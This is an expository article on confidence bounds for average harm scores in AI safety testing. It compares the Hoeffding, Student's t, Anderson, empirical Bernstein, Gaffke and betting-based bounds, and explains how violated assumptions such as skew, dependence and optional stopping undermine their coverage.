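# Confidence bounds on average safety scores, and how their assumptions fail

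## What an upper bound on an average safety score promises

An upper confidence bound on an average safety score is a number that should lie at or above the true average harm of a system's outputs. Testers need one because they cannot examine every output an AI system will ever produce. Instead, they collect a few hundred or a few thousand outputs and score each for harm, usually from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst. The average of those scores is only an estimate, since another sample would have given a different average. So testers add a margin large enough that the result rarely falls below the true average, then compare the result with a threshold.

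Two margins are common. One comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. The other comes from the 1908 paper *The Probable Error of a Mean*, in which William Sealy Gosset, writing as "Student", worked out how far the average of a small sample is likely to differ from the true average. Both margins depend on assumptions about the scores and how the tester obtained them.

### Coverage and failure probability

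Write μ for the target mean, the true average harm score over the population that the claim is about. That population might be all the outputs a system would give to the prompts its users send. Nobody knows μ, but it is a fixed number. The upper confidence bound U depends on which outputs happened to enter the sample, so U is random. The promise is

P(μ ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the failure probability, the largest chance of U falling below μ that the tester will accept. A common choice is 0.05, which makes U a 95 percent bound. The coverage of a bound is how often it lies at or above μ over repeated samples. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, say a bound has guaranteed coverage only if the inequality holds at every sample size, for every δ and for every distribution in a stated class. A bound is valid if it meets this standard at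 the chosen δ.

The 95 percent describes the procedure, not any single result. Once a tester has computed U = 0.08, μ either lies below 0.08 or it does not. If a thousand testers each drew a fresh sample from the same system and computed a valid 95 percent bound, on average up to 50 of them would get a bound below μ, and they could not tell this from their data.

δ limits how often an unsafe system passes a safety test, not the share of unsafe systems among those that pass. Confusing the two is a related misreading of δ, and it matters more in practice. A safety test releases a system only if U is below a threshold. When μ is at or above the threshold, a release requires U to be below μ, which happens with probability at most δ. The share of unsafe systems among those released also depends on what developers submit. Suppose they submit 1,000 systems, of which 900 are slightly too harmful.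 At δ = 0.05, up to 45 of the 900 pass on average. If 45 pass, along with half of the 100 safe systems, nearly half of the releases are unsafe, even though each unsafe system had at most a 5% chance of passing.

A bound on an average also doesn't limit how bad the worst output can be. The target mean is 0.001 if every output scores 0.001, but also if one output in every thousand scores 1, the worst score, and the rest score 0. The bound does limit how often the worst outputs occur. If μ is at most 0.03, no more than 3 percent of outputs can score 1, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.03. That still allows 30,000 such outputs in a million.

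### The Hoeffding bound

Suppose that every score lies between two known numbers a and b, and that the n scores are independent. With X̄ for the sample mean, the Hoeffding bound is

U = X̄ + (b − a)·√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The derivation below follows Barber's lecture-notes chapter *Concentration Inequalities*. A lucky sample, one whose average falls short of μ by more than the margin, makes the bound wrong. We therefore need to limit the probability that μ − X̄ is at least ε.

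The starting point is Markov's inequality: a variable Y that is never negative reaches a level c with probability at most E[Y]/c, where E stands for the expected value. (If it reached c more often, those occasions alone would push its average above E[Y].) Markov's inequality is weak when applied to the scores themselves, so the proof applies it to an exponential. For any λ > 0, the shortfall μ − X̄ reaches ε in just those cases where e^(λn(μ − X̄)) reaches e^(λnε). Hence

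P(μ − X̄ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · E[e^(λn(μ − X̄))].

Independence enters next. The quantity n(μ − X̄) is the sum of the n differences μ − Xᵢ, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. For independent scores the expected value of that product equals the product of the expected values:

E[e^(λn(μ − X̄))] = E[e^(λ(μ − X₁))] × … × E[e^(λ(μ − Xₙ))].

The proof uses independence only in this equality. When scores tend to rise and fall together, the equality no longer holds, and the steps after it are no longer justified.

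Hoeffding's lemma shows that each factor on the right is at most e^(λ²(b − a)²/8). Let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of a factor. At λ = 0, ψ is zero, and so is its slope because μ − Xᵢ averages to zero. The second derivative of ψ is the variance of the score under an altered distribution that gives low scores extra weight but still keeps every score between a and b. A variable in that interval is never more than (b − a)/2 from the midpoint, so its variance is at most (b − a)²/4. Integrating twice gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²(b − a)²/8. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University prove the lemma differently, by comparing the score with a variable that has the same mean but takes only the values a and b. That proof shows that, for a given average, scores that take only the two extreme values are the hardest to bound.

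With all n factors in place,

P(μ − X̄ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε + nλ²(b − a)²/8).

This holds for every positive λ, so the proof is free to pick the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives λ = 4ε/(b − a)², and the result is

P(μ − X̄ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε yields the margin in the formula for U.

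When δ is small, using exponentials gives a much smaller margin than Chebyshev's inequality, an older result that uses only the variance. For 400 scores between 0 and 1 with the largest possible variance, at δ = 0.001, Hoeffding's margin is 0.093, while Chebyshev's is 0.79, which is useless on a scale that ends at 1.

The derivation requires only that the scores be independent and lie within known limits, as Barber's statement of the theorem makes explicit. They need not share one distribution. If score i has its own mean μᵢ, though, the bound covers only the average of the μᵢ. For example, suppose a fixed benchmark has 400 prompts, with one freshly sampled output for each. The outputs are independent, so the bound holds for the system's average harm on those 400 prompts. It does not establish whether users' prompts resemble them.

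### The t bound

Hoeffding's margin is the same whatever the scores turn out to be. A sample in which every output scored 0.01 gets the same addition as one that is half zeros and half ones. The t bound uses the spread of the sample instead:

U = X̄ + t(1 − δ, n − 1) · s/√n.

Here s is the sample standard deviation, computed with n − 1 in the denominator, and t(1 − δ, n − 1) is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. A variable with that distribution falls below this quantile with probability 1 − δ. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial on training methods that include their own safety test, uses this one-sided form.

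Before 1908, people usually treated s as the true standard deviation and read the margin off tables of the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Student objected that s is very uncertain in a short series of experiments. For normal data, he derived the distribution of the error of the mean divided by s, and found that it does not depend on the unknown true standard deviation. The multiplier on s/√n has to be larger for small samples to make up for the uncertainty in s. At δ = 0.05 it is 2.13 for five scores, 1.83 for ten, and 1.65 for 400, which is almost the value for the normal curve. Zabell (2008), in *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"*, places Student's paper first in a series of exact small-sample results. Exact means that for normal data the coverage is exactly 1 − δ at every sample size.

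Harm scores are never normally distributed, because they have a floor and usually a ceiling, and most scores for a reasonably safe system are at the floor. Student warned that his conclusions were "not strictly applicable" to populations known to be non-normal, though he expected serious errors only from very extreme departures. The modern justification for using the t bound on non-normal data is the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent draws from one distribution with finite variance is approximately normal, whatever the distribution's shape, and the approximation improves as n grows. For this reason, *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (Jain, Hickernell and colleagues, 2026) classes the t interval as asymptotic, meaning that its coverage approaches 1 − δ as n grows but is not guaranteed to be at least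 1 − δ at the n a tester actually has.

How large n must be depends on the distribution. Phan and colleagues mention the common rule that n should exceed 30, and they consider the t interval satisfactory for most practitioners once n is above a suitable threshold. In their example of a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the distribution of the sample mean is still visibly skewed with 80 draws.

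Skewed harm scores tend to make the upper bound too low. In samples from a normal distribution, the mean and standard deviation are unrelated, and Student had to show that they were uncorrelated to reach his result. In samples of mostly harmless outputs, they rise and fall together. A sample that happens to miss some of the rare harmful outputs has both an average and a spread that are too low, so the margin added to the average shrinks when it should be large.

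### Four hundred prompts

Suppose a tester draws 400 prompts at random from the population of interest, collects one output for each, and scores each output 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Eight outputs are harmful, so the sample mean is 0.02. At δ = 0.05, the two bounds are as follows.

| | Hoeffding bound | t bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Margin | 0.061 | 0.012 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.081 | 0.032 |
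| Scores needed for a margin of 0.01 | about 15,000 | about 530, if 2 percent of outputs are harmful |

With a release threshold of 0.05, this system passes on the t bound and fails on the Hoeffding bound, from identical data.

Most of the gap between the margins comes from the assumed spread. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) points out that Hoeffding's interval in effect assumes the largest variance possible on the unit interval, 1/4, which is a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation in this sample is only 0.14, which accounts for a factor of about 3.6. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the multipliers, which are 2.45 standard errors for Hoeffding and 1.65 for t.

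The last row of the table follows from solving the margin for n. On the unit interval a Hoeffding margin of ε requires

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

which for δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 is 14,979. Precision is the expensive part. Halving the margin takes four times as many scores, while cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the requirement only to about 23,000.

The t bound is smaller, but its coverage can be less than the stated 95 percent. Suppose that the true rate of harmful outputs were 3.2 percent. The t bound would then fall below the true rate whenever the sample contained eight or fewer harmful outputs. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of that is 10.5 percent, about twice the stated 5 percent. The Hoeffding bound is too loose. With 400 scores it can never be below 0.061, even if every output is harmless, so its coverage for a system with a true rate of 3.2 percent is 100 percent. Jain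 and colleagues call such an interval valid but conservative, and the conservatism means that a developer has to run more tests or see some safe systems fail. Tighter valid bounds exist for any scores with a known range, and exact binomial bounds exist for scores that are only ever 0 or 1.

### Why the scores need a known range

The t bound does not require the tester to know the range of the scores, but it can fail at any sample size. A two-point example in lecture notes from the University of Chicago, adapted here to harm scores, shows how. Suppose an output is harmful, with score 1, with a small probability p, and otherwise harmless, with score 0. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the sample contains no harmful output. The sample mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t bound is zero too, while the target mean is p. For n = 400 and p = 0.00026, or about one harmful output in 3,800,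 this happens in nine tests out of ten. For any larger n, there is a smaller p with the same effect. By the central limit theorem, the approximation eventually becomes good for each distribution, but the sample size needed depends on the distribution, which the tester does not know.

*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves that no formula can give a useful upper bound on a mean unless the tester rules out some distributions in advance. The theorem covers any class of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and a mixture of two members is also a member. Suppose that a procedure produces a set of values that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution in such a class. Then the set also contains any other given number with probability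 at least 1 − δ. A valid 95 percent upper bound would therefore have to exceed a million, or any other figure, in at least 95 percent of samples, which would make it worthless.

The proof uses harmful outputs too rare for the sample to reveal. Changing a nearly harmless system so that one output in a million has a harm score of ten million raises the target mean by about 10. A sample of 400 outputs contains none of these harmful outputs 99.96 percent of the time, and the data then look the same as data from the original system. A bound that covers the new mean in 95 percent of samples must therefore be at or above 10 in nearly 95 percent of samples from the original system. With a harm score of ten billion, the bound must rise to 10,000, and larger scores push it up without limit.

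A known range of scores prevents this problem. If every score lies between 0 and 1, changing one output in a million can raise the mean by at most one millionth. Jain and colleagues explain that the theorem requires every real number to be the mean of some distribution in the family, and a fixed interval [a, b] violates that requirement. Other restrictions can also prevent the problem, such as normality or, as they mention, a known limit on kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. For harm scores, a known range is by far the easiest assumption to defend, because the scale's designer sets it.

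For an upper bound on the average, a ceiling on the scores matters more than a floor. Some valid upper bounds need only a ceiling, as Phan and colleagues show, although Hoeffding's formula needs both. A floor alone does not help. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, applies the theorem to scores that are never negative, and the contamination argument still works there because the rare score lies far above the rest. For open-ended measures of harm, such as money lost or people injured, no number of tests gives a useful valid bound on the average without an upper limit or some other restriction. A tester can cap the measure, but the bound then covers the average of the capped measure.

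### The conditions behind each bound

Both formulas return a result for any list of numbers, so a tester who has broken one of the conditions gets a figure that looks just like a valid one.

| Condition | Hoeffding bound | t bound |
|---|---|---|
| Known range | Needed | Not needed |
| Sample mean close to normal | Not needed | Needed |
| Independent scores | Needed | Needed |
| Identically distributed scores | Not needed, but the bound then covers the average of the individual means | Assumed |
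| Sample from the population of interest | Needed | Needed |
| Sample size fixed in advance | Needed | Needed |
| System chosen without the test data | Needed | Needed |
| Score that measures the harm meant | Needed | Needed |

The range has to come from the scale, not the sample. A tester who uses the highest observed score as b assumes that the sample contains the worst output, which is less likely the smaller the sample is.

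Scores are independent if, once the distribution is fixed, one gives no information about another. Independent scores that also share one distribution are called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Repetition is the simplest way to lose independence. If a tester uses 40 prompts and records the same answer to each ten times, the file holds 400 scores but only 40 independent ones, and the correct Hoeffding margin is 0.19 instead of 0.061. Student noted a related problem in laboratory work, where estimates of the standard deviation from pairs of successive experiments were nearly always too low because successive experiments were positively correlated.

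The bound applies only to the population from which the prompts were randomly sampled. If the tester draws prompts from last year's logs, μ is the average harm on prompts like last year's. If the safety claim is about a different population, the tester can't detect the difference from the sample alone, because it contains nothing from that other population.

A sample size fixed in advance rules out the common habit of testing until the result looks good. A tester with this habit might recompute the bound after every new score and stop as soon as it drops below the threshold. Each look gives the bound another chance to fall below μ by luck, so the overall probability of failure grows. If the scores vary at all, the law of the iterated logarithm (a theorem on how far running averages stray from the mean) implies that a tester who continues indefinitely is certain to see either bound fall below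 μ at some point. Shekhar and Ramdas therefore restrict ordinary confidence intervals to samples of fixed, non-random size. For data that arrive in a stream, they recommend confidence sequences, which cover the target mean at all sample sizes at once but have wider margins.

Choosing among systems causes the same problem as choosing when to stop testing. If a developer tests 20 candidates on separate samples, and each bound has a 5 percent chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is 64 percent. A developer who then releases the candidate with the lowest bound is quite likely to pick one whose bound is too low. UMass avoids this by splitting the data before training. It uses one part to find a candidate, by any method, and the other only to test that candidate once.

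Of the conditions behind the bound, statistics can do least about whether the score measures harm correctly. The bound applies to the average of the scores that the procedure assigns. If the procedure gives 0 to half of the harmful outputs, a valid bound of 0.03 on that average is compatible with a true harm rate of 0.06. More data would make the estimate of the average score more precise but wouldn't correct the scoring errors.

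## Small samples of graded harm scores

Some tests grade each output on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of marking it harmful or harmless. These tests often have few scores, since each one may take an expert's time. With so few scores, the coverage of the t bound can drop far below 1 − δ, and the Hoeffding bound can be so high that no system passes.

### Simulations with a known average

Measuring coverage requires scores whose true average is known, so Phan and colleagues drew artificial scores from three distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Beta(1, 5) has a mean of 1/6, with most scores near 0 and a tail towards 1, somewhat like the harm scores of a fairly safe system. The uniform distribution is symmetric around 1/2, and beta(5, 1) mirrors beta(1, 5), with most scores near 1. For each distribution and sample size, they drew 10,000 samples, computed several bounds at δ = 0.05, and plotted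 each bound's average and 5th percentile. If the 5th percentile lies below the true mean, the bound is too low in more than 5 percent of samples.

With small samples, the t bound failed this check for beta(1, 5) and uniform scores, but not for beta(5, 1). By direct calculation, the t bound from only two scores is too low in 11.7 percent of samples from beta(1, 5), 6.8 percent from the uniform distribution and 2.8 percent from beta(5, 1). The error rate therefore depends heavily on the direction of the skew, and harm scores are usually skewed the same way as beta(1, 5).

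The Hoeffding bound holds for all three distributions, but it is wide. With ten scores its margin is 0.387, so the bound averages 0.55 on beta(1, 5) scores, more than three times their true mean of 0.17.

Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, ran a similar study with uniform, beta and 0-or-1 scores. They drew 10,000 samples for each combination of distribution, sample size and confidence level, and counted how often a bound lay at or above the true mean. They were mainly checking a new bound that they could not yet prove valid. The results were consistent with guaranteed coverage, and the intervals were much narrower than those of earlier valid methods.

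Simulations test only the distributions that someone thought to try. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, searched more systematically. He limited the scores to 0, ½ and 1 and computed coverage for 3,321 distributions over those values by going through every possible sample, which removes simulation error. The lowest coverage of the two-sided 95 percent t interval was 6.1 percent with five scores, 11.8 percent with ten and 31.4 percent with thirty.

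These figures follow from the 3,321 distributions varying the probabilities in steps of 1/80. If 79 outputs in 80 get the same score, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one exception is 1 − (79/80)ⁿ, which gives all three percentages. Without an exception, every score in the sample is identical, so the t interval shrinks to a single point that misses the true mean. With finer steps, the lowest coverage would be even lower.

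### One severe output in a hundred

The same failure can occur with far more than thirty scores. Suppose that an output is severe, with score 1, with probability 0.01, and otherwise has a minor flaw that scores 0.02. The target mean is

μ = 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0298.

A tester collects 100 independent scores. The probability that the sample contains no severe output is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6 percent. In that case, all 100 scores are 0.02, the sample standard deviation is zero, and the t bound is 0.02, which is a third below the target mean.

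Another 37.0 percent of samples contain exactly one severe output. Their mean is 0.0298 and their standard deviation is 0.098, which gives a t bound of 0.046. The bound is even higher for samples with two or more severe outputs. The t bound therefore fails only on samples with no severe outputs, but these are so common that its coverage is 63.4 percent instead of 95 percent. If the release threshold were 0.025, this system would be too harmful to release, but a safety test based on the t bound would pass it more than a third of the time.

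On a clean sample, the Hoeffding bound is 0.142, well above the target mean. But with 100 scores the margin alone is 0.122, so even a system that scored zero on every item could not meet a threshold of 0.1.

### Why thirty scores are not a safeguard

The common rule that n should exceed 30 does not help in this example. With 30 scores, 74 percent of samples are clean, so the t bound fails in 74 percent of tests.

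Collecting more scores doesn't steadily lower the failure rate either. The rate is 7.3 percent with 260 scores but 24.7 percent with 270. A sample with exactly one severe output has a t bound of about 0.02 + 2.6/n, which drops below 0.0298 between n = 260 and n = 270. Beyond that point, the t bound fails on samples with one severe output as well as on clean samples.

For smoother distributions, a standard approximation (the first term of an Edgeworth expansion) gives the failure rate of the t bound at δ = 0.05 as roughly

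0.05 + 0.11·γ/√n.

Here γ is the skewness, the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is positive when the long tail points towards high scores. To keep the failure rate under 6 percent, n has to exceed about 120·γ². Beta(1, 5) has a skewness of 1.18, so about 170 scores are enough. The example has a skewness of 9.8, so it needs roughly 12,000.

A fixed rule such as "n above 30" doesn't account for this dependence on γ. Estimating γ from the data doesn't fix the rule, because the samples that cause the problem contain no severe outputs and so show no skew.

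### Anderson's envelope

The Hoeffding bound uses only the sample mean. Several valid bounds get closer to the target mean by using the whole sample. T. W. Anderson published the oldest of them in 1969.

Anderson's method works with the cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the share of all outputs with a score of at most x. Sort the sample so that z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ zₙ, and set zₙ₊₁ = 1, the ceiling of the scale. Suppose for a moment that the tester knew the heights uᵢ = F(zᵢ). They would fix how much probability lies between neighbouring scores, but not where in the gap it lies. The average is largest if all of it sits at the upper end of each gap, which gives

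m(z, u) = 1 − Σ uᵢ·(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ), with the sum running from i = 1 to n.

Learned-Miller and Thomas call this the induced mean. If the heights are right, or too low, the target mean cannot exceed it.

The tester doesn't know the heights, but the sample limits how low they can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to 0.5, F is nowhere more than β = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below the share of the sample at or below the same score. Anderson's bound is the induced mean with

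uᵢ = max(0, i/n − β).

In effect, this replaces the lowest-scoring fraction β of the sample with the worst possible score. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.122, so the bound for a clean sample in the example is 0.878 × 0.02 + 0.122 × 1 = 0.140.

On this scale, β is also Hoeffding's margin. Moving a fraction β of the sample up to 1 raises the average by at most β, so Anderson's bound is never above Hoeffding's for δ up to 0.5, as Learned-Miller and Thomas prove. On the clean sample, Anderson's bound is only slightly lower, at 0.140 compared with 0.142. A tester can use simulation to find a slightly smaller β, which lowers Anderson's bound to about 0.138.

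### The empirical Bernstein bound

Maurer and Pontil's 2009 bound uses the sample standard deviation s, as the t bound does, but adds a term that protects against an s that is too small by luck. For scores between 0 and 1 it is

U = X̄ + s·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The 2/δ appears because the method splits the failure probability between two risks, a misleading mean and a misleading standard deviation. On a clean sample, the middle term is zero, as is the whole margin of the t bound. The last term is still 0.087, so the bound is 0.107 and covers the target mean.

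The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than Hoeffding's margin, so the bound works well when there are many scores and they vary little. It is a poor choice for very small samples, because with nine or fewer scores the last term alone exceeds 1. Phan and colleagues observe that Anderson's bound is usually much tighter unless the variance is very small relative to the range and n is large enough. Clean samples are such a case, since their variance is zero.

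### Random heights: the bounds of Gaffke and of Phan and colleagues

Anderson's heights are deliberately pessimistic at every score at once, although bad luck rarely strikes everywhere together. Norbert Gaffke's 2005 bound uses random heights instead. If scores have a continuous distribution, the unknown heights F(z₁), …, F(zₙ) behave like n sorted random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever that distribution is. Learned-Miller and Thomas, who rediscovered the bound before they learned of Gaffke's work, compute it as follows:

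1. Draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and sort them.
2. Use them as the heights u₁, …, uₙ and compute the induced mean m(z, u).
3. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000, and take the 1 − δ quantile of the results.

An equivalent recipe is to add one imaginary output with the worst score to the sample, give the n + 1 scores random weights that sum to 1, and take the 1 − δ quantile of the weighted average. The imaginary output is what keeps a margin on a clean sample. If every score equals c, the bound has the closed form

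U = 1 − (1 − c)·δ^(1/n),

as Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, show. With c = 0.02 and n = 100, it is 0.0489.

The argument behind this plausible recipe has a gap. The real heights depend on the sample that the tester drew, and a lucky sample goes with unusual heights, whereas fresh random numbers are unrelated to the sample. Learned-Miller and Thomas could prove coverage only for scores with two possible values, one of them the ceiling, which includes the example here. In 2021 Phan and colleagues still listed the bound among those that perform well but lack a proof.

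They closed the gap in their method by making it more cautious. The tester first chooses a function T that ranks all possible samples, for instance by the average of the squared scores. For each draw of random heights, the method finds the largest induced mean among all samples that T ranks no higher than the observed one. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these maxima.

Phan and colleagues show that, for any sample x, the probability that a fresh sample ranks no higher than x is at most the probability that the maximum for x reaches μ. If the bound for x is below μ, the second probability is at most δ. All samples with bounds below μ therefore belong to a set of lowest-ranked samples whose total probability is at most δ, so the tester draws one with at most that probability. The proof works for any T that the tester chose before seeing the data.

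With T equal to Anderson's bound, the resulting bound is never above Anderson's or Hoeffding's, again for δ up to 0.5. Each random draw requires solving only a linear program, which takes a few seconds in total for 50 scores and 10,000 draws. Ranking by the average squared score gave substantially tighter bounds in the paper's main simulations.

This caution now looks unnecessary for most uses, because Gaffke's bound has a proof. In *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved the conjecture Gaffke made 21 years earlier. Their theorem covers independent, non-negative variables with means of at most 1. To get an upper bound on harm, the tester applies it to (1 − X)/(1 − θ), where X is the score and θ is a candidate value for the target mean. This variable is non-negative for any score up to 1, so the upper bound requires the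 scores to have a known maximum but no minimum.

Phan and colleagues take their maximum over a set of samples that always includes the observed one, so their bound cannot be below Gaffke's. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) contains the more general result that Gaffke's bound is at least as tight as any valid bound that ranks samples in the same order.

The proof appeared in an eight-page preprint in July 2026, so specialists have had little time to look for errors. Abraham's calculations offer some independent support. He checked every outcome for three possible scores and up to 13 observations, and found that each one-sided bound had at least its stated coverage.

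### Betting against a candidate mean

Another family of valid bounds comes from a game. Take a candidate θ for the target mean and imagine a gambler who believes that the true mean is lower. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each score X multiplies this wealth by

1 + λ·(θ − X)/(1 − θ).

The gambler makes money when an output's score is low and loses money when it is high. The stake λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of wealth the gambler loses if an output gets the worst score.

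If the true mean is θ or higher, each factor averages at most 1, so the gambler's expected final wealth is also at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the final wealth reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The tester runs the game for every candidate θ, rejects each one that leaves the gambler with at least 1/δ (20 units for δ = 0.05), and reports the lowest rejected value as the upper bound.

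In the example, a gambler with λ = 0.8 who sees 100 scores of 0.02 reaches 20 units against every candidate of 0.056 or more, so the bound is 0.056. If one output is severe, the gambler loses 80 percent of the accumulated wealth and the bound rises to 0.075. With λ = 1, the bound on a clean sample would be 0.049, but a single severe output would wipe out the gambler's wealth against every candidate and raise the bound to 1.

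The gambler can vary the stake from one score to the next, as long as each stake depends only on earlier scores. Much of the work on betting concerns streaming data and bounds that hold at every stopping time. When the sample size is fixed, the gambler needs a wealth of 1/δ only at the end and can choose stakes accordingly. Václav Voráček and Francesco Orabona's STaR-Bets, from 2025, recalculates the stake after every score from the wealth still needed and the number of scores left. The gambler stakes more after falling behind and stops betting once the target is reached.

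If the stake changes as the scores come in, the bound can depend on the order of the scores. A tester who tries several orders and reports the lowest bound loses the guarantee.

Ming and colleagues describe a version without this problem. For each candidate, it uses the constant λ that would have produced the most wealth on the observed scores. Choosing λ after seeing the scores would normally invalidate the guarantee, but an inequality from their earlier work shows that for independent scores the wealth still reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. They prove that the resulting bound is never below Gaffke's.

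### The bounds on the example

The table gives the bounds for the two most common kinds of sample in the example, with n = 100, δ = 0.05 and a target mean of 0.0298.

| Bound | No severe output (36.6% of samples) | One severe output (37.0% of samples) | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0.020 | 0.046 | No |
| Hoeffding | 0.142 | 0.152 | Yes |
| Anderson | 0.140 | 0.150 | Yes |
| Maurer and Pontil | 0.107 | 0.143 | Yes |
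| Phan and colleagues, ranking by squared scores | about 0.05 | about 0.13 | Yes |
| Betting, λ = 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.075 | Yes |
| Betting, best λ in hindsight | 0.049 | 0.075 | Yes |
| Gaffke | 0.049 | 0.066 | Yes |

No valid bound can be below 0.0489 on a clean sample unless it adds randomness of its own. If severe outputs had a probability just under 2.95 percent, the target mean would be just under 0.0489, and clean samples would occur in slightly more than 5 percent of tests. A bound that was any lower on clean samples would fall below that mean in more than 5 percent of tests. Gaffke's bound and the hindsight bet both equal this minimum, which is about a third of Hoeffding's value.

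The method of Phan and colleagues does well on the clean sample but badly on the sample with one severe output. It ranks samples by average squared score, which is the same for that sample as for one in which every output scores 0.10. The two therefore rank equally, and the bound has to be high enough for both.

With a threshold of 0.05, this system is safe enough to release. It would pass in 73.6 percent of tests with the t bound, in 36.6 percent with Gaffke's bound and in none with Hoeffding's. Maintaining coverage lowers the pass rate, but the reduction shrinks with more scores. With a threshold of 0.025, the same system is unsafe. A developer using Gaffke's bound would then need 586 scores of 0.02 in a row to pass, which would happen in 0.3 percent of tests.

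### The bounds across many distributions

A method might look better on one example than it does in general, so Abraham's comparison tests two-sided 95 percent intervals on 3,321 distributions over the scores 0, ½ and 1. The table gives each method's lowest coverage and average width across these distributions.

| Interval | Lowest coverage at n = 5, 10, 30 | Mean width at n = 5, 10, 30 |
|---|---|---|
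| Student's t | 6.1%, 11.8%, 31.4% | 0.619, 0.451, 0.251 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1%, 99.2%, 99.1% | 0.878, 0.728, 0.470 |
| Anderson | 99.1%, 99.2%, 99.1% | 0.802, 0.648, 0.426 |
| Maurer and Pontil | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1.000, 1.000, 0.847 |
| Betting (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas) | 99.1%, 98.2%, 94.6% | 0.797, 0.592, 0.323 |
| Gaffke | 97.6%, 96.3%, 95.4% | 0.648, 0.472, 0.268 |

Abraham attributes the betting method's 94.6 percent result to approximations in his calculation, not to a failure of the method. With 30 scores, the Hoeffding interval is 75 percent wider than Gaffke's. With 5 or 10 scores, the Maurer and Pontil interval covers the whole scale, so it is uninformative.

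Gaffke's interval guarantees coverage and is only 5 to 7 percent wider on average than the t interval, which leaves little reason to use the t bound on small samples of bounded scores. Ming and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the ratio of the Gaffke interval's width to that of the usual normal interval tends to 1, provided the scores vary at all.

They also compared Gaffke's interval with STaR-Bets and other betting methods on five distributions, including uniform scores and 0-or-1 scores with a 10 percent rate of ones. Gaffke's interval was the shortest on all five. But they averaged only five repetitions and have no theorem that ranks it against STaR-Bets, so this comparison is provisional.

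Ming and colleagues constructed a valid rule whose interval is sometimes tighter than Gaffke's and never looser. They don't offer it as a practical replacement because, for three or more scores, the improvement affects only exceptional samples and may not move the interval's endpoints.

Computing the bound is no longer much of an obstacle. Learned-Miller and Thomas found that 10,000 random draws were enough at δ = 0.05, though smaller values of δ need more. Simulation error can make the result slightly lower than the true bound. Abraham's software computes an interval without simulation in under a millisecond.

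### When prompts have different average harm

Gaffke's guarantee applies to the average score only if all the scores have the same mean. This condition holds when a tester draws prompts at random from the population of interest, but not for a fixed benchmark, where some prompts invite more harm than others. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* explains that when the means differ, a lower confidence bound is guaranteed only for the largest of them. By symmetry, an upper bound on harm is guaranteed only for the mean of the safest prompt, which is of no use to the tester.

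Hoeffding's bound still covers the average over the benchmark, and so does the bound from a bet with a stake fixed in advance. When the means are unequal, the gambler's expected wealth is a product of unequal factors, which is never larger than it would be if every factor equaled their average. A tester with a fixed benchmark of 100 prompts could therefore set λ = 0.8 beforehand and, on scores like those in the example, report 0.056 or 0.075 instead of Hoeffding's 0.142 or 0.152.

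## Pass-or-fail tests with few or no failures

Many safety tests record only whether each output passed or failed. If a failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0, the target mean is the true failure rate, which determines the whole distribution of scores. The t bound doesn't use this fact, and it does worst when a system has few or no failures, which is the result developers hope for.

### Intervals that shrink to a point

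Most published evaluations of language models that report any uncertainty rely on the central limit theorem. For a share p̂ of successes on N questions, the usual 95 percent interval is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), which is nearly the t interval when N is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual interval on artificial data. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes, N = 3, 10, 30 and 100, or 80,000 datasets in all. They repeated the experiment five times.

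With 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and even less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results many times, also contained it too rarely. If the sample has no failures, the resamples can't have any either.

The 92.5 percent figure overstates coverage for safety tests with few failures, because it averages over true rates from 0 to 1, and only 2 percent of those are within a percentage point of 0 or 1. When the true failure rate is 1 percent, as in the earlier example of one severe output in a hundred, coverage with 100 trials is only about 63 percent.

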